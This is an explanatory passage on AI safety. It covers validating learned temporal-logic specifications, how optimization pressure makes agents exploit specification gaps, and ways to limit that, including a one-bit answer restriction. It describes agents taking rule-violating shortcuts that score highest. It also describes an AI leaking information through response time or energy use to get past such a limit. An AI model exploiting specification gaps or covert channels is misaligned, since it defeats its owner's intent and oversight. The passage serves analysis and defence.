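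### When learning reduces the problem

A learned specification is an improvement if people can find its errors with less effort than it would take them to write a good specification themselves. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the best model's specifications were correct for 77.8 percent of problems. A reviewer who accepted all the correct ones would have to catch about 82 percent of the faulty ones for at most 5 percent of the accepted specifications to be wrong. People judging temporal logic formulas did much worse, so review by eye wouldn't be enough. Hidden tests could catch enough of the faulty specifications, but someone has to supply the right answers for those tests.

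The number of tests needed for validation rises steeply with the required reliability. For the learned LTL formulas, 60 random tests without a disagreement were enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below about 5 percent. To show that it was below 0.01 percent, the figure assumed for the proof, a person would have to judge about 30,000 random tests without a single disagreement. If the agent later gets a tool that overwrites files, even those tests would not show how the formula handles it.

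Optimization can invalidate the 5 percent figure even if the specification and the environment stay the same. Suppose one in every 2,000 actions that a rule allows would violate the owner's intent. An agent that picks 100 allowed actions at random has about a 5 percent chance of at least one violation. Now suppose the agent compares several allowed actions at each step and takes the one that best serves its task. In the worst case, the violations are shortcuts that always score highest:

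| Allowed actions the agent compares at each step | Chance of a violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the violations didn't help with the task, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many actions the agent compared. An estimate of s from ordinary use therefore applies to a stronger optimizer only if the gaps in the specification don't help with the task. The owner can't assume this about gaps that nobody has found.

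The other option is to limit the optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a score with very little information about the designer's wishes can still make an agent better than an uninformed one if its behavior stays close enough to the uninformed agent's. In practice, developers can penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, or stop training early. The theorem doesn't establish how far is too far, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

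Ammann describes a stricter limit for problems with one correct answer. If the AI has to prove that its answer is correct and unique, it can only give that answer or none. That leaves it at most one bit of influence, so it can't search among many acceptable answers for one that exploits a gap in the specification. But a reader of Ammann's article points out that an AI could also convey information through its response time or energy use. The one-bit limit therefore holds only if the specification also covers time and energy.
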